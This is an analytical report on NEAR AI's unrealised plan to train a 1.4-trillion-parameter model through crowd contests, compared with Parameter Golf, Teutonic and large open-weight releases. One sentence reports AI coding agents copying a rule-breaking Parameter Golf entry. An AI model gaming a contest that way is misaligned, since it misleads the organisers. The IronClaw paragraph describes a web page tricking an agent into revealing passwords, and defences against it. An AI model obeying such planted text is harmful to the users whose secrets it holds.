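The contests would start with models of 0.5 billion parameters. By the same arithmetic, training one on 10 billion text tokens costs about $40, so a thousand entrants could test many ideas cheaply. But the organisers would have to tell good entries from lucky ones, and the improvements would also have to work in larger models.

Standard benchmarks are poor at distinguishing small models early in training. TII's *NeurIPS 2025 E2LMC* (2026) describes a competition to find better tests for models of 0.5 to 3 billion parameters at this stage. On the usual benchmarks, such models score close to chance, and larger ones do not reliably beat smaller ones. On MMLU, where each question has four answer choices, the smallest models stay around 25%.

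Much of the trouble comes from the format, because a model normally has to answer MMLU questions by choosing the letter A, B, C or D, which small models have not yet learned to do. If the tester instead compares the probabilities the model assigns to the full text of each answer, scores rise steadily with training and clearly distinguish larger models from smaller ones. HellaSwag, a test of common sense, also gives a clear signal early in training, but models trained on scientific text and on general web text score about the same on it. NEAR AI had left the choice of benchmark open, and it would have mattered a great deal. A contest scored on HellaSwag would have given little credit to an entrant who had found better scientific data, although data preparation was one of the main tasks NEAR AI set.

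The evidence on larger sizes is more encouraging. Hall reports that Marin's formulas predict the performance of models 300 times larger to within 0.2%, and that a 129-billion-parameter model came within 1% of a forecast published before the run. These forecasts are of loss, which measures how badly a model predicts unseen text and changes more smoothly than benchmark scores. Small runs also expose faults. Before the 535-billion-parameter run, Marin trained four models of 1.6 to 27.7 billion parameters, using about 1% of the computing needed for the final run. Huxiu reports that the team noticed abnormal adjustments in these smaller models and added a safeguard to keep the training from going out of control.

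A jump from 0.5 billion to 1.4 trillion parameters would go far beyond this evidence. It would need about 8 million times as much computing if the amount of text grew in proportion to the model. NEAR AI's plan was more cautious. Each step would make the model about four times larger and use about 16 times as much computing, well within the range that Marin has forecast successfully. Still, predicting how one recipe will perform at a larger size is easier than predicting which of two closely matched recipes will do better there. An idea that helps only large models would lose in the first round and never be tested at a larger size. Some problems, such as spreading experts over hundreds of GPUs, hardly arise at 0.5 billion parameters.

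Polosukhin's figure of a thousand participants was realistic for a well-funded contest. In 2026 OpenAI ran Parameter Golf, in which entrants had ten minutes on eight H100s to train the best model that would fit, with its code, into 16 megabytes. OpenAI's *What Parameter Golf taught us* reports that the contest drew more than 1,000 participants and 2,000 submissions in eight weeks, and that a sponsor provided $1 million of computing. The TII competition drew far fewer entrants. Of the 128 teams that registered, only 12 made a valid submission.

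Parameter Golf also showed that a popular contest makes a lot of work for its organisers. Most entrants used AI coding agents, and many submissions were small changes to the current leaders. When an entry that broke the rules got a very good score, other agents sometimes copied it. On some days OpenAI received hundreds of submissions, and it built an AI system to decide which ones people should check. The contest also produced useful ideas. One entrant introduced an efficient form of exclusive self-attention, a change to how a model relates words to each other. Marin's 535-billion-parameter model also uses exclusive self-attention. Nothing shows that Marin got it from the contest, but the technique was evidently useful at both sizes.

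Bittensor has come closest to NEAR AI's combination of contests, crypto rewards and a trillion-parameter goal. After the makers of Covenant-72B left the network in April 2026, Bittensor co-founder Jacob Steeves announced Teutonic, a project that would work up from 1 billion parameters to 1 trillion, according to TAO Daily's *Teutonic Is Live. Const Is Cooking*. BlockEden.xyz's *Bittensor's SN3 Bets the Network on a Trillion-Parameter Training Run* (2026) put the largest run in mid-to-late May.

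From June to August, participants competed to improve a model of 8.6 billion parameters. Anyone could train a new version of the current champion, by any method and on any data. An evaluation program compared the two on the same passages, and the challenger replaced the champion only if its loss was lower by a statistically reliable margin. dendriteholdings' *Teutonic-I 10B* reports that challengers won 203 of 2,163 comparisons in 70 days. The best model averaged 62.3% on 11 benchmarks, against 57.6% for Covenant-72B, which is eight times larger. That is a strong result for open competition, but the score may overstate the model's ability because dendriteholdings has not documented the training data or any check for benchmark questions in it.

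The next Teutonic model is to have 110 billion parameters, less than a tenth of NEAR AI's target. Its weights were still random numbers, ready for the first entrants to train, according to greyAll's *Teutonic-II 110B Genesis*, an August 2026 copy of the model card.

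## What NEAR AI did from 2025 to December 2026

NEAR AI's own contest left far less of a public record than Parameter Golf or Teutonic. Polosukhin announced in November 2024 that the first round, for models of 0.5 billion parameters, was open. Since then, NEAR AI does not appear to have published a list of entrants, a score, a winner or a trained model. It also does not appear to have issued or sold a model token.

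In January 2025 NEAR AI's blog had two posts, one announcing the launch and one introducing an early version of an AI assistant. In April 2026 the blog's 12 most recent posts, which went back to 18 March 2025, were about products, partnerships and the enclave design. None of their titles mentions a contest, a model of NEAR AI's own or a token sale. A post published between the January list and 18 March 2025 could be missing from both lists.

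AI developers usually share models and data on Hugging Face and code on GitHub. In July 2026 NEAR AI's only Hugging Face collection contained the *Proof of Response* paper and three sets of test questions, but no model. In June 2026 NEAR AI had 71 code repositories on GitHub. None of the six most popular mentioned the contests in its description, and NEAR AI had archived the one called "nearai" with the note "Deprecated".

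The monthly contests more likely ended early than continued without NEAR AI publishing a result. If they had continued, they would have reached about their 25th round by December 2026, and organisers who need new entrants every month usually attract them by publicising scores and winners. People may still have competed, and NEAR AI may have told entrants their results privately, kept small models outside its Hugging Face collection, or deleted a page.

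By May 2025 NEAR AI was recruiting a different group, developers of agents, which are AI programs that carry out tasks for a user. In *Build powerful, user-owned AI agents*, it offered them free hosting and inference. A developer could copy someone else's agent, change it and publish the new version within minutes.

### Training becomes the last step

Polosukhin gave his fullest later account of the plan in his September 2025 interview with The Cognitive Revolution. "We're not going to build one model," he said. NEAR AI now aimed to build a process that would keep producing models, and he set out the order of the steps.

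The first step was inference in enclaves, so that companies that had already trained models could upload them in encrypted form and earn money when people used them. The next step was a market for benchmarks. Anyone could write a test, on astronomy or the oceans for example, and a company could let others test their models on its questions without revealing the questions. Fine-tuning on private data would follow. A research institute with ocean data could work with someone who knew how to train models but would never see the data, and the two would share the income. Training a large model from scratch was "our final step", and Polosukhin said this was where things got really complicated.

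Polosukhin still planned for people to compete to select and arrange training data. The organisers would compare their methods by training models of a few different sizes, then use the best method in a larger run. But he no longer described a single series of rounds leading to a single model. Instead, anyone could propose a model, issue a token for it and choose which contributions to include.

The launch post had made the 1.4-trillion-parameter model NEAR AI's first goal, but Polosukhin now treated it as an example of what people might do with a platform, and nobody had committed to building it. He said he would probably choose the components himself if he started such a project, while somebody else might use the same system to train a 70-billion-parameter model. TWIML AI's summary of its interview with Polosukhin covers open training and token rewards but does not mention the model.

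Labenz asked who would decide which version of a model was good, since a model can score well on benchmarks and still be unpleasant to use. Polosukhin replied that the market would decide, and that a person could publish their own taste as a benchmark like any other. This gives users more information, but it doesn't help the organiser of an expensive training run, who has to choose a recipe before anyone can try the finished model.

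### Products that run other developers' models

NEAR AI released the first products of this new phase, Cloud and Private Chat, on 3 December 2025. Cloud lets software developers send requests to open-weight models running in enclaves, and Private Chat is a chat application that uses Cloud. NEAR AI named three customers at the launch: Brave, for the test version of its web browser; OpenMind, which makes software for robots; and Phala. NEAR AI put the added delay at 5 to 10%, compared with the 1 to 5% Polosukhin had given in September.

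In the same announcement, NEAR AI called Cloud a step towards the system described in its March 2025 preprint. It expected growing use to make the NEAR coin "the native asset" of its AI cloud. It did not mention separate tokens for individual models. The difference matters to investors because the NEAR coin does not entitle its holder to a share of any model's revenue.

On 4 February 2026 NEAR AI (2026) began to offer anonymous use of three closed models: OpenAI's ChatGPT 5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Pro Preview. A gateway in an enclave passes each request to the provider. NEAR AI promised that the providers would not see users' data, but the models run on computers that their developers control and must process the text of a prompt to answer it. The gateway can therefore hide who sent a prompt but not its contents. Polosukhin had launched the 2024 plan to build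 something better than "for-profit, centralized AI", but NEAR AI now also gave users access to such AI.

On 23 February, NEAR AI launched IronClaw, a program for running AI agents, and a marketplace for GPUs that support enclaves. An agent often needs a user's passwords, and a malicious web page might trick it into revealing them. IronClaw keeps passwords and similar secrets out of the text the model reads, limits what each tool may do, and records the agent's actions. NEAR AI's *IronClaw* also describes a memory the agent can search and a way to add tools without a restart.

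IronClaw has been much more popular than NEAR AI's earlier software. By June 2026, about 12,400 GitHub users had bookmarked it, compared with 115 for the archived "nearai" repository. NEAR AI's work on benchmarks also shifted toward agents. Its *nearai-bench*, which grew out of IronClaw, tests whether agents can hold a conversation, use tools and fix software. These tests would be of little use for ranking half-billion-parameter models early in training.

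In a July 2026 description of its work, NEAR AI listed private inference, agents and user-owned data, but no model of its own. Its data project, Trace Commons, lets people keep the records of what their agents did and share them if they wish, for example to improve future models. The description names only Polosukhin as founder. Skidanov's current role, if any, is unclear.

By mid-November 2026, a week after the breach of its servers, NEAR AI was offering 64 models, 11 of them in enclaves. *Private AI inference you can verify* lists all 11 as open, so the public catalogue did not include a locked model of the kind Polosukhin had proposed. One of the 11 was Moonshot AI's Kimi K3, which has 2.8 trillion parameters, twice as many as the model NEAR AI had planned to train. At 4 bits per parameter, Kimi K3 needs about 1.4 terabytes of memory, which fits on eight B300 chips.

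NEAR AI charged $3.30 per million text input tokens and $16.50 per million output tokens for Kimi K3. It advertised its enclave service at the same price as ordinary inference. If customers will not pay extra for privacy, or NEAR AI does not think it can ask them to, charging for privacy looks like a weaker way for a locked model to repay its buyers.

### Dropped or postponed

NEAR AI's work over these two years can be read as preparation for the model. The company has followed the sequence Polosukhin gave in September 2025, starting with inference. Of its later products, the GPU marketplace could supply machines for training, and Trace Commons could supply data. Running Kimi K3 has also given NEAR AI experience of serving a very large model.

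The other reading is that NEAR AI dropped the plan but still uses its terms. In November 2024 the contest came first and was already open, so putting training last was a change. NEAR AI's November 2026 home page offers neither of the intermediate steps, which were the market for private benchmarks and the shared fine-tuning, and NEAR AI has not given a date for training from scratch. Private inference and agents also make sense as a business without any training, so they are weak evidence that training will follow.

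The second reading fits the 2024 plan better. That plan, a series of contests leading to one named model, seems to have lapsed by September 2025. The first reading may still be right about the broader ambition, which Polosukhin had not given up when he spoke to The Cognitive Revolution.

### Larger open models from other companies

Google had released a model with more parameters than NEAR AI's target before Polosukhin announced that target. Hugging Face's *Model Card for Switch Transformers C* describes a Google research model with 1.6 trillion parameters and open weights, and the site's file history shows that the page existed by November 2022. The model was an experiment in mixture-of-experts design. Google had trained it only to fill in missing words, so users had to train it further for practical tasks.

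The first general-purpose open-weight model with more than 1.4 trillion parameters seems to have been DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released on 24 April 2026, about 17 months after NEAR AI's announcement. In *DeepSeek V4*, Willison (2026) judged it the largest open-weight model at the time, ahead of a 1.1-trillion-parameter version of Kimi. *DeepSeek-V4* (DeepSeek-AI, 2026) reports that DeepSeek's model has 1.6 trillion parameters, uses 49 billion of them at a time and was trained on 33 trillion text tokens.

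The six-operations rule gives about 9.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP for that training. At the price and efficiency assumed earlier for NEAR AI's model, the computing would cost about $13 million. That is less than a tenth of the $160 million NEAR AI had hoped to raise, though it leaves out DeepSeek's experiments, staff and later training stages. The finished model is an 865-gigabyte download, small enough for a server with eight H200 chips, and its licence lets anyone run it without paying DeepSeek. A locked model of similar size and quality would have had to compete with it.

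Others soon went further. Meituan, a Chinese company, had also reached 1.6 trillion parameters with LongCat-2.0 (Country News, *Chinese startup unveils world's largest open AI model*). Moonshot released the weights of Kimi K3 on 27 July 2026 (Lv, 2026, *Moonshot AI Says Kimi K3 Is World's First Open-Source 3T-Class Model*). Kimi K3 uses 104 billion parameters at a time (Moonshot AI, *Kimi K3*), more than twice as many as DeepSeek-V4-Pro. In October Moonshot announced Kimi K3.1 Pro, a further-trained version with about 3 trillion parameters, and promised to release its weights on 4 November (Franzen, 2026, *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership*).

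Companies built these models without selling model tokens to the public. Trilogy AI's *The Gap Closes Again* (2026) describes DeepSeek as a spin-out from a hedge fund in Hangzhou. Moonshot sells subscriptions, and demand was so high that it stopped accepting new subscribers three days after unveiling Kimi K3. Krywko's *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* (2026) suggests that Moonshot would still give away the weights because other organisations can then run the model on their own machines, which spreads it much further than Moonshot's computing capacity would allow.

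This weakens Polosukhin's argument that open developers have no sustainable business, although it is too early to know whether these companies will recover their costs. His argument about dependence still stands, because the companies could decide differently about their next models.

Open models have also stayed fairly close to the best closed ones. Epoch AI found that the most capable open-weight models had trailed by an average of four months since January 2026. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) put the gap at about 4.4 months, based on the length of the tasks that models can complete. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) estimated that Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind on 3 December 2026 and Amazon's Ergo 177. A new open model of 1.4 trillion parameters would therefore no longer stand out for its size, and to stand out for its ability it would have to beat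 models only a few months behind the leaders.

Mozilla examined 16 notable open releases in August 2026 and found that none came with the data recipe that the Open Source Initiative's definition requires. Fully public training data, which NEAR AI has promised, would still be unusual for a model of this size.

Several developers have released both weights and data for other models. Nvidia published training datasets and recipes with its 120-billion-parameter Nemotron 3 Super, according to *Nvidia's Open Salvo, OpenAI's Amazon Deal, Grok Cuts Video Prices*. A Swiss public consortium trained a national model on public supercomputers and released the weights, data and training code, according to the introduction to the report by Mozilla's chief technology officer, Raffi Krikorian. Marin also released the weights and data for its 535-billion-parameter model. A chip maker, public institutions and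 a charitable foundation supplied the computing for these three models, so their developers didn't need to restrict access to the weights to repay investors.
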